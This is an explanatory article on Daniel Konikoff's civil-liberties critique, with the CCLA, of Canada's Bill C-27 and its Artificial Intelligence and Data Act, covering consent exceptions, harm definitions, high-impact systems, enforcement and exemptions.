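# Daniel Konikoff's civil-liberties critique of Canada's Bill C-27 and its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

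## Bill C-27, its AI law and Konikoff's part in the debate

Daniel Konikoff is a criminologist at the University of Alberta. While Parliament studied Bill C-27, he ran the privacy, technology and surveillance program of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA), a national rights group. The bill, which never passed, combined a new privacy law for businesses with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), Canada's first proposed law on AI in the private sector. Konikoff argued that the bill put commercial interests ahead of people's privacy, that AIDA recognized too few of the harms AI can do, and that AIDA left its most important terms for the government to define later. He also wanted a regulator independent of the minister, and he objected to the exemption for national security agencies. He and two CCLA colleagues made these arguments in a written brief in September 2023. On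 2 November 2023, he presented some of them in person to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (the industry committee).

### From police technology to the CCLA

Konikoff came to AI law from the study of policing. His student profile at the University of Toronto's Centre for Criminology & Sociolegal Studies lists his interests as police technologies, big data surveillance and predictive justice. His earlier projects covered serial homicide, cannabis law and how robbery teams organize themselves. Before his doctorate, he volunteered on bail reform and police record checks at the John Howard Society, a criminal justice charity. In June 2019 the Broadbent Institute, a progressive think tank, published his *Big Data and Criminal Justice*, which introduces general readers to the use of large datasets in criminal justice and its possible benefits and harms.

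He later joined the first group of graduate fellows at Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society. CrimSL News' *Daniel Konikoff, Inaugural Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society Graduate Fellowship* (2021) describes his project there, which dealt with the digital tools police use for investigation and surveillance, particularly a Canadian "risk-driven tracking database". The University of Alberta's *Welcome to new hire* (2024) mentions a further project on how Canada governs police use of facial recognition. That interest carried over into his testimony, where he called biometric data (body measurements, such as the geometry of a face) perhaps the most vulnerable data people have.

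Konikoff's start date at the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) is clearer than his end date. *CrimSL PhD candidate Daniel Konikoff at CCLA* (Doherty, 2023) announced on 9 June 2023 that he was now interim director and that his first work there was a submission to a Senate committee. The submission is dated 19 May 2023, so he had started by then. He still had the interim title when he testified in November. His CCLA author page has posts up to 17 January 2024, which show that besides Bill C-27 he worked on a cybersecurity bill and wrote up the association's interventions in privacy cases at the Supreme Court. On 1 July 2024 he became an assistant professor of sociology at the University of Alberta, which describes him as the program's former director, without the "interim". If he was formally promoted, it happened between November 2023 and July 2024. Tamir Israel now directs the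 program, according to the CCLA's *Staff and Board* page, and the association's later statements on AI law are not Konikoff's.

Konikoff was still a doctoral candidate when he testified; he finished his doctorate in 2024. He trained in criminology, and none of these biographies lists a law degree. His lack of legal training shows a little in the transcript published by the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (2023). When a Conservative MP asked how the privacy act's purpose clause should read, Konikoff replied that he would need a moment to review the language. When a Liberal MP asked how long it might take to start over on AIDA, he said that he did not really understand how these processes work. The brief's detailed drafting proposals also carry the names of Tashi Alford-Duguid, a staff lawyer, and Noa Mendelsohn Aviv, the CCLA's executive director and general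 counsel. Konikoff himself contributed knowledge of how institutions, especially the police, adopt surveillance tools.

### What was in the bill

François-Philippe Champagne, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, tabled Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022. Its short title, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, referred to ten principles for the digital economy that the government had published in 2019. Much of the bill was a second attempt at privacy legislation. *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), a Library of Parliament guide for members, traces the privacy provisions to Bill C-11 of November 2020, which died when Parliament dissolved for an election in August 2021.

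AIDA was the new part of the bill, and it surprised many people. Teresa Scassa (2023), who holds a research chair in information law at the University of Ottawa, points out in *Regulating AI in Canada* that no public discussion or consultation came before it. In his December 2021 instructions to Champagne, the prime minister had mentioned AI only in connection with standards and with support for Canadian research and innovation.

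The first of the bill's three acts, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA), would have replaced the privacy rules in the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), the 2000 federal privacy law for business. Companies would still normally have needed consent to collect or use someone's personal information, with a list of exceptions that included two new ones, for certain business activities and for disclosures with a "socially beneficial" purpose. People would have gained the right to have a company erase their data and to get an explanation of decisions by automated systems. The Privacy Commissioner, an officer of Parliament who oversees federal privacy law independently of ministers, would have gained the power to issue orders, such as requiring a company to stop collecting data.

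The second act would have set up the Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal. Under the CPPA, the commissioner could have recommended a financial penalty, but only the tribunal could have imposed one, up to $10 million or 3% of a company's global revenue, whichever was higher. The tribunal would also have heard appeals against some of the commissioner's decisions. For the most serious breaches of the CPPA, a company would have faced prosecution and a fine of up to $25 million or 5% of its global revenue.

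AIDA was the third act proposed in Bill C-27. The House of Commons approved the bill in principle on 24 April 2023 in two votes, 205 to 109 and 203 to 112, according to the Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session*. The industry committee opened its hearings that September, and Konikoff spoke at the eighth hearing. The bill was still with the committee when the session ended in January 2025.

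### How AIDA would have worked

Most of AIDA dealt with businesses. Its duties fell on anyone who designed, developed, offered or ran an AI system in the course of international or interprovincial trade. The technology lawyer Barry Sookman went through the act clause by clause, and the sequence he sets out runs roughly like this:

1. Assess whether the system is a "high-impact system".
2. If it is, set up measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm and of "biased output". The second term covers AI output that treats a person adversely, "without justification", on a ground that human rights law prohibits, such as race or sex.
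3. Monitor whether people comply with those measures and whether the measures work.
4. Keep records of all this, including the reasons for classing the system as high-impact or not.
5. Publish a plain-language description of a high-impact system on a public website: its intended use, the kind of content or decisions it produces, and the steps taken against its risks.
6. Notify the minister as soon as feasible if use of the system causes material harm, or is likely to.

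For example, if software for ranking job applicants counted as high-impact, the company selling it would have to look for ways the ranking could hurt people, such as by marking down older applicants. It would also have to address those risks, check that its measures worked, and publish a description of the system online. If the software did not count as high-impact, the company would have to keep a record of why, and most of the other duties would not apply.

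The act relied on ministerial orders for enforcement. The minister could demand a company's records. If there were reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken the rules, the minister could order an audit at the company's expense and then order the company to act on the findings. The strongest power was to order a company to stop using a high-impact system if it posed "a serious risk of imminent harm". Breaches of the duties carried fines of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue. The minister could appoint a senior official from the minister's own department as AI and Data Commissioner to help with enforcement.

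The second, shorter part of AIDA would have made it a crime to build or use an AI system with personal information that one knew to be illegally obtained. It would also have criminalized releasing a system with intent to defraud the public, and releasing one that caused serious harm if the person knew such harm was likely or was reckless about it. Individuals would have faced up to five years in prison.

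### Statutes and regulations

Nobody could tell from the text of the bill whether the job-ranking software was a high-impact system. AIDA defined a high-impact system as one that met the criteria "established in regulations", and there were no regulations yet. Much of the dispute over Bill C-27 is about these missing criteria.

A statute is a law that Parliament itself passes. According to the Department of Justice Canada's *How new laws and regulations are created*, a bill goes through three readings in one chamber, where a committee studies it in depth, holds public hearings and may change it. The bill then goes through the same process in the other chamber and finally receives royal assent. Regulations are also law and bind people just as statutes do, but Parliament does not make them, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Making Federal Acts and Regulations*. It passes an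 act that authorizes someone else to make them, usually a minister or the Governor in Council (the Governor General acting on the advice of cabinet). Officials consult interested parties, publish a draft in the government's official gazette, take comments and then publish the final version, which does not need a vote in Parliament.

It is normal for a law to leave details to regulations. Parliament could hardly debate every food safety rule or oil storage tank specification, to use two of Department of Justice Canada's examples. But Scassa was struck by how much AIDA left to regulations. Cabinet would decide which systems were high-impact, how companies should assess this, what they had to do about risks, what counted as material harm, and which breaches would draw administrative penalties. The minister would settle the details of record-keeping and the public descriptions.

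Sookman, who worried mostly about the burden on industry, compared the act to "morphable puzzle pieces with no pictures of the puzzle on the box". In March 2023, Green MP Elizabeth May read the definition of a high-impact system aloud in the Commons and asked, "When will we know what the bill means?" (openparliament.ca). That July, Konikoff (2023) called Bill C-27 "empty legislation in search of substance" in an opinion piece for the Ottawa newspaper *The Hill Times*.

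Cabinet can amend a regulation without going back to Parliament. The government favoured this because AI changes quickly and a statute takes years to revise. The CCLA objected that a later cabinet could remove protections an earlier one had written into regulations.

### Who wanted what

The government presented AIDA's open-ended wording as deliberate. Champagne told the Commons in November 2022 that the act could "grow and evolve over time" (openparliament.ca, *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022*). On 28 November 2023 he sent the industry committee the full text of amendments to the act in five areas, including the meaning of "high-impact" and the role of the AI and Data Commissioner (Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, 2023).

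In the CCLA's *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology regarding Bill C-27*, Konikoff, Alford-Duguid and Mendelsohn Aviv (2023) wrote that if Parliament was not going to scrap AIDA entirely, it had to "heavily amend its most problematic features". Thirteen of their 23 recommendations concern AIDA. When the industry committee questioned him in November, Konikoff leaned further towards favouring a restart. He said he would not start over on the CPPA, but that AIDA was a matter of starting over, separating it from the rest of the bill, "or at least making some sort of decision".

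Others wanted AIDA dropped from the bill. Tim McSorley of the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, a coalition concerned with the effects of national security law, asked the industry committee to have it withdrawn and replaced with a better framework. Matthew Hatfield of OpenMedia, which campaigns on internet policy, wanted members to split it from the privacy reform and send it to a full public consultation. Scassa also recommended scrapping it and consulting properly. The Public Interest Advocacy Centre, a consumer group, went furthest and urged Parliament to reject the whole bill, arguing that PIPEDA protected people better than the CPPA would.

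These groups disagreed much more about what to do with AIDA than about its quality. When a Conservative MP asked the witnesses on 2 November to rate it from one to ten, Konikoff first said "south of five", then lowered his score to two after McSorley said two. Sam Andrey of the Dais, a Toronto think tank, wanted the act amended and gave the highest clear score, a three, "maybe". The panel does not represent opinion across the country well, because most of its members came from groups that campaign on privacy or civil liberties.

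People who wanted the bill passed soon tended to cite the risks of delay. Champagne had told the Commons that the government wanted "to act quickly" on the risks of AI. Tony Van Bynen, a Liberal on the industry committee, worried that the law was already in "catch-up" and asked Konikoff how it would ever get ahead. Sharon Polsky of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, who opposed the bill, said some supporters disliked it but had waited 20 years for privacy reform and did not want to wait another 20.

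They also had a practical reason to hurry. The European Union lets personal data flow to Canadian businesses without extra safeguards because it judged PIPEDA adequate in 2001, and Charland and colleagues noted in 2022 that a reassessment under Europe's newer, stricter rules was due. This was a reason to pass the CPPA quickly, but not to rush AIDA or keep the two in one bill.

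## What the bill would protect, and what it left to regulations

### Privacy as a fundamental right

Konikoff and his co-authors started with the CPPA's purpose clause, section 5, because courts and regulators read a law in light of its purpose. The section aimed to recognize both people's right of privacy in their personal information and "the need of organizations to collect, use or disclose personal ...". They objected that this weighed a right against a commercial interest and favoured the commercial interest. Their first recommendation was to call privacy a fundamental human right in the bill's preamble and in section 5. Their eleventh was to do the same in section 4 of AIDA, which listed only two purposes: regulating trade in AI systems and prohibiting certain conduct that may cause serious harm.

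Section 5 of the CPPA mentioned a right to privacy, so the brief was wrong to complain that the substance of the CPPA did not explicitly mention one, but the section did not call the right "fundamental". On 26 September 2023, two weeks after the date of the brief, Champagne offered to add that word, and he followed up with a letter on 3 October.

The offer changed very little text. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #89 for Industry, Science and Technology*, the Conservative MP Rick Perkins asked Mark Schaan, a senior official in the industry department, which words in section 5 would change. Schaan expected "fundamental" to be added and the rest to stay the same. Perkins objected that the right and the business need would still have equal weight, because the clause joined them with "and". Schaan replied that companies could not meet their needs at the expense of the right, but he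 conceded that this limit would not appear in the clause. Perkins had the stronger argument on the wording, though a court might well have given "fundamental" some weight.

At the hearing on 2 November, Konikoff commended the minister for the change to the CPPA but said his "gripe" was that it did not extend to AIDA (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence*, 2023). He wanted the law to respect privacy at every stage of data's life, including when a company feeds it into an AI system. The government did not take this up. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) merges the minister's November amendments into the text of AIDA, and the purpose clause in that version still does not mention privacy.

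### Consent and sensitive information

The CPPA's new exception for "business activities", in section 18, would have removed the need for the person's knowledge or consent. Three of the activities were fairly concrete: providing something the person had asked for, keeping the company's systems secure, and keeping its products safe. The fourth was "any other prescribed activity". "Prescribed" means set out in regulations, so cabinet could have added activities later. Section 18(3) made a separate exception where a company had a "legitimate interest" that outweighed any potential adverse effect on the person.

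Konikoff and colleagues wanted to delete both provisions, along with the phrase "in any other prescribed circumstance" in section 75(f), which dealt with de-identified information (data that no longer identifies a person directly but might still be traced back to them). They feared that a company would read "legitimate interest" as "maximizing profit" and would itself decide whether its interest outweighed the harm to its customers.

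The Liberal MP Iqwinder Gaheer pointed out that the business-activities exception had two safeguards. A reasonable person would have to expect the collection or use, and the company could not use the information to influence the individual's behaviour or decisions. The brief quotes these conditions without discussing them. John Lawford of the Public Interest Advocacy Centre replied that a reasonable-person test takes away the individual's choice, because someone who finds a coffee chain's tracking creepy could no longer refuse it if a reasonable person would expect it.

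Tony Van Bynen told Konikoff that the Privacy Commissioner would keep the provision for "any other prescribed activity" but limit it to activities necessary for a specific purpose. Konikoff said that Parliament could either remove the phrase or restrict it more clearly, so long as it left no large opening for later additions. The commissioner's version looks like the better option, since it keeps some room for unforeseen uses and limits them in the statute.

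The brief's treatment of section 12 is weaker. Konikoff and colleagues describe the section as containing exemptions from consent, but the words they quote from it place an extra limit on companies. They allow companies to handle personal information only for purposes a reasonable person would consider appropriate, "whether or not consent is required". The factors for judging what is appropriate included the company's "legitimate business needs" and whether the loss of privacy was proportionate to the benefits. The CCLA wanted to strike out both, but removing the proportionality factor would have given companies one less test to meet. Section 12 also required companies to consider less intrusive methods only if these came "at a comparable cost and with comparable benefits". The CCLA's proposal to delete that condition would clearly have helped people.

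Under the CPPA, how long a company could keep information and how well it had to protect it depended partly on how sensitive the information was. The bill treated children's data as sensitive but did not define sensitive information in general. The CCLA proposed a list: health and financial data, ethnic and racial origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, genetic and biometric data, and sexual orientation. The bill defined personal information as any "information about an identifiable individual", and the CCLA wanted the definition to include examples, such as location data and online identifiers. The list of sensitive data is credited to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), although financial data is not among the GDPR's special categories. Sharon Polsky of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada doubted that anyone could write an exhaustive list, and preferred categories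 that Parliament would review often.

At the hearing Konikoff singled out biometric data, because companies often collect it without people's knowledge. The brief's main commercial example in Canada is Cadillac Fairview, a shopping mall owner. It collected 5 million photos of shoppers without their consent and used facial recognition to analyze their age and gender, for unspecified business purposes. This happened under the old law, PIPEDA. The CPPA's business-activities exception would probably not have covered it, because few shoppers expect a mall to analyze their faces. It is less clear whether the legitimate-interest exception would have, since the company would have made the first judgment about whose interest was greater. Naming biometric data as sensitive in the act would have made that judgment harder to get wrong.

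Van Bynen also asked about "consent fatigue", people's tendency to click through requests they haven't read. Konikoff replied that he didn't think consent "should be something that we can be fatigued of". He admitted that it is hard to get people to engage with "very boring, very stuffy privacy policies", and later suggested that companies write them in their users' own language, which could mean using memes on an app where teenagers look at memes. He mentioned Jonathan Obar, a York University scholar who is trying to make privacy policies more user-friendly.

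The committee's chair, Joël Lightbound, a lawyer, was not convinced. He said that he doesn't read the terms either, and called online consent "a bit overrated" because the user and the company are so unequal. He drew a comparison to tenancy law, where the legislator sets the terms. His objection is a problem for the CCLA, which calls meaningful consent the "cornerstone of privacy" in its brief but also complains there that companies have far more power over data than individuals do. A more readable policy does little for someone who needs the app anyway. But Lightbound's argument supports firm limits on what companies may do with data, and section 18 would have loosened those limits. The fact that people don't read policies doesn't justify letting companies stop asking for consent.

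### What counted as harm

AIDA recognized three kinds of harm, and only to individuals: physical or psychological harm, damage to property, and economic loss. Konikoff and colleagues thought this far too narrow. They relied on the law professor Margot Kaminski, who argues that laws built around managing risk tend to undervalue harms that are hard to measure, such as injuries to dignity or autonomy. They wanted AIDA to cover "material or immaterial" harm, a phrase from the EU's proposed AI Act, and to name threats to privacy, dignity and autonomy.

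In the mall case, the shoppers whose faces a camera captured suffered no "harm" as AIDA defined it, unless they were harmed psychologically. AIDA did give privacy some protection by making it a crime to use illegally obtained personal information. But privacy law helps determine what is illegally obtained, so wider consent exceptions in the CPPA could have narrowed that crime. Konikoff told the committee that the exceptions could "trickle down to AIDA". He did not explain how, but narrowing the crime is one plausible way.

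The CCLA also wanted AIDA to recognize harm to groups. The Dais and Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023) supports the same change because some harm to individuals is difficult to prove and can be seen only by looking at a whole population. It also lists harms that have no single victim, such as election interference. Konikoff took part in an October 2023 roundtable that informed the submission, though participants did not endorse it.

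Scassa draws on Kaminski too, for the arguments in favour of risk regulation. One is that rules applied in advance can deal with harm "on a collective level", so individuals do not each have to go to court. AIDA adopted this kind of regulation but defined harm in terms of individuals, which lost some of that advantage.

### An invented example: the hiring tool

Suppose a hiring tool screens two equally qualified groups of 500 applicants, one under 45 and the other 45 or older. It selects 150 people (30%) from the younger group for interviews and 100 (20%) from the older group. If the tool treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap this wide less than once in a thousand screenings.

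At the younger group's rate, 150 older applicants would have got an interview, so the older group lost 50 interviews. But nobody can say which 50 people lost them. The tool rejected 400 older applicants, and 350 of them would have been rejected even at the higher rate, so each of the 400 has about a one-in-eight chance of having lost an interview to the bias. That makes it very hard to show that a particular individual suffered an economic loss, and AIDA's definition of harm did not cover the loss to the group.

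AIDA's other duty would still have covered the tool. The official summary on openparliament.ca refers to risks of "harm and biased output", and biased output included a recommendation that adversely differentiates "directly or indirectly" on a prohibited ground such as age. The tool could do this without seeing anyone's date of birth, by marking down long careers. If the tool counted as high-impact, the company would have had to assess and reduce this risk, and it could have found the problem just by comparing 30% with 20%.

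The brief goes too far when it says that AIDA "disregards" AI's role in group harm. The Dais and Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy point out that the definition of biased output also refers to individuals, and a company's lawyers might have relied on that wording. The duty was also limited to the grounds in the Canadian Human Rights Act. If the tool had favoured applicants from rich families, neither definition would have covered it, unless the gap was also correlated with race or another listed ground.

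The CCLA's proposal to count biased output as a harm in itself would have mattered more than the brief explains. In the tabled version of AIDA, the duty to notify the minister and the minister's power to stop a system both depended on harm, and neither provision mentioned biased output. The company with the hiring tool would have had to reduce the gap, but it would not have had to notify the minister about it.

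### "Without justification"

The company might also have argued that the gap was justified, and AIDA did not define justification. Konikoff and colleagues said it was "anti-rights" to suggest that bias against a member of a disadvantaged group could ever be justified. They wanted the reference to justification removed, along with section 36(a), which would have let cabinet define justification by regulation.

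Canadian human rights law allows some justified distinctions. Under the Canadian Human Rights Act, an employer can defend a rule that disadvantages a protected group by proving that it is a "bona fide occupational requirement". This means, roughly, that the job requires the rule and the employer cannot accommodate the people it excludes without undue hardship. The standard is demanding. In 1999, applying similar provincial law, the Supreme Court of Canada rejected a fitness test for British Columbia forest firefighters that far more men than women could pass, because the government had not shown that the job required it.

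If AIDA's definition of biased output had omitted the phrase "without justification," the bill would have been stricter than the Canadian Human Rights Act, from which it took its prohibited grounds. An AI tool that applied a lawful eyesight standard to bus drivers would have produced biased output, and the company would have had to reduce a difference that human rights law permits. Equity programs would have been protected without the phrase, since the definition separately excluded measures meant to reduce a group's disadvantages.

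The objection to section 36(a) is much stronger. Courts and human rights tribunals have worked out over decades what counts as a justification, and AIDA would have let cabinet write its own version. The CCLA feared that companies would disguise bias behind "pre-approved 'justifications'". Parliament could have addressed this by tying "justification" to the tests in the Canadian Human Rights Act, but the brief does not propose that. Champagne's amendments left "without justification" in the definition.

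### High-impact systems

These duties applied mainly to high-impact systems, which the tabled bill did not define. Konikoff and colleagues asked whether a high-impact system was one that did the most harm, affected the most people or had the most business users. They concluded that Parliament could not make informed amendments because "there is hardly any law to amend".

When the minister's office called this a "flexible framework" in May 2023, the CCLA replied that the office was confusing having no rules with being agile. Scassa likewise argues that agile regulation needs a regulator that experiments, measures the results and adapts, and that AIDA merely moved the rule-making from Parliament to the executive. She also warns that governments sometimes never make the regulations a law depends on. Parliament passed an anti-spam law in 2010 that gave people a right to sue, but 12 years later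 that right still had no effect because the government had not drafted the regulations.

As an alternative, the CCLA recommended risk tiers like those in the EU's AI Act, then a proposal. The proposal banned some uses outright, including social scoring by public authorities and the live identification of people in public spaces by their faces or other biometric data. High-risk systems had to meet requirements before going on sale. For limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, the main duty was to tell people they were dealing with AI. Minimal-risk systems faced no new rules.

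Champagne outlined his own list in October 2023 and spelled it out in his November amendments. In the covering letter the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry acknowledged that the most consistent feedback had been a request for more clarity. A system would be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses fell into one of seven classes:

1. employment decisions, including recruitment, pay, promotion and dismissal
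2. decisions about whether to provide someone with a service, what kind, at what cost and how soon
3. the use of biometric information to identify people without their consent, or to assess their behaviour or state of mind
4. the moderation and ranking of content on search engines and social media
5. health care and emergency services, except medical devices, which other rules already covered
6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies about a person in a case before them
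7. tools that help police officers carry out their duties

This met the CCLA's most basic objection. The hypothetical hiring tool would clearly have counted as high-impact, and members of Parliament now had specific text to amend. A witness quoted by openparliament.ca called the new definition "a very significant step in the right direction" but also wanted the list to cover dangerous capabilities, such as autonomous self-improvement, as well as uses.

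The amendments only partly answered the worry that a later government could weaken the rules. The seven classes would have been in a schedule to the act, but cabinet could have added, changed or deleted a class by regulation. It would first have had to consider the severity and extent of possible harm, including effects on human rights and on society. But the amendments did not change the definition of harm or the risks that companies had to reduce. Much of the detail was also still missing. The amended act listed eight requirements that a company had to meet before putting a high-impact system on the market, and six referred directly to regulations.

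The amendments did not ban anything the EU proposal would have banned. AIDA would have let companies sell software that they claim can read a person's state of mind, if they managed the risks. In response to the October outline, the Dais and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy said that researchers had debunked this practice as pseudoscience and that the law should prohibit it. The CCLA's case for an "unacceptable" tier is convincing here, because reducing a tool's risks doesn't help much if the tool cannot do what its seller claims.

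### Transparency and contesting a decision

The tabled version of AIDA required companies to publish descriptions only of high-impact systems. Konikoff and colleagues wanted transparency requirements for every AI system, possibly including an explanation of how it reached its decisions, information about its training data and a measure of its accuracy. They also argued that people should be told when an algorithm is in use and be able to opt out of its use in decisions. A patient, for example, should know if a doctor's office feeds their information into a diagnostic AI.

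The proposal went further than the EU model it cited, which left minimal-risk systems unregulated. It is hard to see who would benefit if a spam filter's maker had to publish an account of its training data. The Dais and Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy also wanted minimum requirements for lower-impact systems, but warned against burdening small businesses with too much reporting.

Champagne accepted a small part of this. His amendments would have required the operator of any AI system, high-impact or not, to ensure that people were told it was an AI if they could reasonably mistake it for a human. This would have covered a customer-service chatbot, but it would not have helped the applicants in the hiring example, who never communicate with the tool that ranks them.

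The CPPA might have given those applicants a right to an explanation, but the Bloc Québécois MP Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay noted at the hearing that it would not have let them object to the automated decision or have it reviewed. Quebec's privacy law provides for both. Konikoff agreed that Bill C-27 should have similar provisions and suggested the GDPR as a template, because it gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. His testimony went further than the brief, which has no numbered recommendation on this.

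Savard-Tremblay then asked whether people could contest such a decision before any body. "No. I don't think so," Konikoff said. His answer was a little too broad, because an applicant who got no explanation could have complained to the Privacy Commissioner, and one who suspected age discrimination could have gone to a human rights commission. But Sam Andrey of the Dais confirmed the main point, that people could request information about a decision that significantly affected them but had no right to appeal it or have a human review it.

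## Who would enforce the law, and which government uses it exempted

### The minister's powers

AIDA had no complaints procedure, so someone who suspected an AI hiring tool of bias could not have filed a complaint under it. Enforcement depended on what the minister chose to investigate. The minister could order audits and shutdowns, publicize breaches and, as Charland and colleagues explain, file most orders in the Federal Court, which would then enforce them like its own. Courts would decide fines after a prosecution. Administrative penalties, which need no prosecution, would not have been available until cabinet wrote regulations for them.

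The AI and Data Commissioner had only the powers that the minister delegated. The minister could delegate any power except making regulations, but did not have to delegate any, or even appoint a commissioner.

Konikoff and colleagues objected that the department that had drafted the law would also write its regulations and enforce both. In their petition, they asked for the Privacy Commissioner to take over. They also saw a conflict in the minister in charge being responsible for promoting AI. For example, if the industry department funded a Canadian AI firm that then sold a faulty hiring tool, the official deciding whether to audit the firm would answer to the minister who had announced the funding.

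Recommendation 17 was that Parliament either create an independent regulator or have the minister share oversight of ministerial orders with the Privacy Commissioner. Shared oversight would have been quicker to set up because the commissioner already has an office and staff. But it would have kept the minister involved, and the risks of AI are broader than privacy, as Sam Andrey of the Dais told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. For example, a hiring tool that marks down older applicants is mainly an equality problem.

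The brief doesn't specify who would appoint an independent regulator. Andrey preferred that Parliament do it, or cabinet at a minimum. A regulator can have some independence inside the industry department if the law gives it its own powers. The Competition Bureau is already part of that department, and cabinet appoints its commissioner.

Andrey also wanted people to be able to complain to the AI and Data Commissioner, and wanted audits that did not depend on suspicion. He said the minister needed reasonable grounds to start any investigation. That was true of audits, but the minister could ask for a company's basic records without such grounds. The privacy half of the bill supports his point about complaints, because the CPPA, unlike AIDA, let people complain to the Privacy Commissioner and protected employees who reported a breach.

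### Companies judging their own systems

Under section 7, companies would have decided for themselves whether their systems were high-impact. Konikoff and colleagues feared that companies would run high-impact systems without identifying them as such. In recommendation 18, they proposed giving the decision to an independent third-party assessor.

Companies had an incentive to conclude that their systems were not "high-impact", since that freed them from most of AIDA's duties. The minister could demand a company's recorded reasons, and skipping the assessment was an offence, but the minister would first have had to know that the system existed.

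The CCLA's remedy looks too expensive. A system has to be assessed before anyone knows whether it is high-impact, so every AI system within AIDA's scope, including spam filters, would have needed an outside assessor. It would be cheaper to let companies classify their own systems and let a regulator challenge the results.

The government moved towards this in November 2023, when the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry proposed amendments that would let the AI and Data Commissioner demand a company's assessment and require the commissioner to tell the company, with reasons, whether they agreed with it. The amendments also made the test for a high-impact system more objective, covering any system with an intended use that "may reasonably be concluded" to fall within a listed class.

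The amendments required a third party to check the compliance of general-purpose systems, such as the models behind chatbots, before they went on the market. They did not require this for high-impact systems, such as facial recognition for police, and it is hard to see why.

### What the amendments did for the commissioner

The minister acknowledged the conflict-of-interest complaint, and the amendments moved most investigative powers from the minister to the AI and Data Commissioner. The commissioner could audit a company directly, whereas the tabled bill had only let the minister order the company to arrange an audit. During an audit, the commissioner could enter business premises, copy data and test the AI system. A likely breach was now enough to justify an audit, which was closer to what Andrey wanted.

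The minister could still have asked for an audit, but the commissioner would have had to refuse if there were no reasonable grounds for one, and explain why in writing. The commissioner would also have published an annual report on enforcement.

These amendments would have made investigations more independent, but the commissioner would have stayed inside the industry department. The minister would have kept the power to order a company to fix a system or withdraw it. The minister could also have taken over investigations by leaving the commissioner's post empty, because the commissioner's powers would then have gone to the minister. Konikoff had testified almost four weeks before the amendments came out. They addressed some of the objections about enforcement but wouldn't have created the independent regulator requested in the brief.

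### The tribunal

The CCLA had a similar objection to the privacy tribunal. Cabinet would have appointed the tribunal's members on the recommendation of a minister, who would have been the industry minister by default. Recommendation 10 would have ended the minister's role, restricted private hearings and allowed appeals to a court.

The tribunal act only partly supports these complaints. A comparison by Fasken, a Canadian law firm, shows that the act required at least three of the tribunal's three to six members to have experience in information and privacy law, up from one in the 2020 version. Members could serve terms of up to five years, and cabinet could remove them only for cause. The act did not require them to be "bureaucrats", as Konikoff and colleagues called them.

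It is not unusual for a minister to recommend adjudicators, since cabinet appoints federal judges on the justice minister's advice. The stronger objection is that the minister who promotes business would have recommended these members. They could serve further terms of up to three years, so a member hoping for one would have depended on that minister.

The brief quotes the exception that allowed private hearings but not the rule that hearings be public. Section 15(4) required public hearings but allowed private ones to protect confidential information or where a public hearing "would not be in the public interest". The public-interest exception was vague, and Parliament could usefully have removed it. The CCLA also wanted the tribunal to need a judge's order to keep a ruling private, but section 18 already required the tribunal to publish its decisions and reasons, while protecting complainants'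 identities.

Konikoff and colleagues also wrote that the tribunal's decisions "would not even be eligible for appeal". That is correct, but the losing side could still have gone to court, because section 21 made the decisions final "except for judicial review under the Federal Courts Act". A court has less power to correct a tribunal on judicial review than on appeal. On judicial review, it normally asks whether the decision was reasonable and the procedure fair, and it usually sends a bad decision back. On appeal, it can generally substitute its own answer on a question of law.

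The CCLA proposed "removing section 21 to allow for appeals", but removal alone would not have created a right of appeal, because in Canada that right exists only where a statute grants it. People would have been left with judicial review, which they already had.

An appeal would also have lengthened a process that other witnesses already thought too slow. John Lawford of the Public Interest Advocacy Centre expected companies to challenge every decision that went against them, and he estimated the added delay at one to two years. People harmed by a breach could not have sued for damages until those proceedings were over.

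At the hearing, the Liberal MP Iqwinder Gaheer made the case for the tribunal to Konikoff. He cited Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, who had told the committee that a "properly constituted" tribunal could improve access to justice. Gaheer added that its specialists could work faster than ordinary courts. He asked whether the CCLA's wish to remove the minister's role meant that it would support the tribunal. Konikoff said the question was "contested" and returned to the tribunal's lack of independence. When Gaheer asked what he would do differently, Konikoff replied that his job was to point out concerns and that it was "not necessarily on me to entirely reconstitute a legislative body".

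A witness can reasonably decline to design an institution on the spot, but recommendation 10 also proposed removing the minister's role without saying who should recommend members instead. Earlier in the hearing, Lawford's colleague Yuka Sai had offered a complete alternative, in which the Privacy Commissioner would impose penalties and appeals would go to the Federal Court.

The government has since dropped the tribunal. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026), a privacy bill introduced on 15 June 2026, would set up a commission instead. According to WeirFoulds, another law firm, appeals under the bill would go to the Federal Court.

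### What section 3 left out

Section 3(1) of AIDA exempted any federal "government institution" as defined in the Privacy Act, which governs personal information held by federal bodies. *Re: Bill C-27, Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022 (AIDA)* (2024) quotes the definition, which covers departments, federal Crown corporations, and a list of other bodies. The listed bodies include the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which is the federal police force, and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS).

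Section 3(2) excluded products, services and activities "under the direction or control of" the defence minister, the director of CSIS or the chief of the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which collects foreign signals intelligence. Regulations could add the head of any other federal or provincial department or agency.

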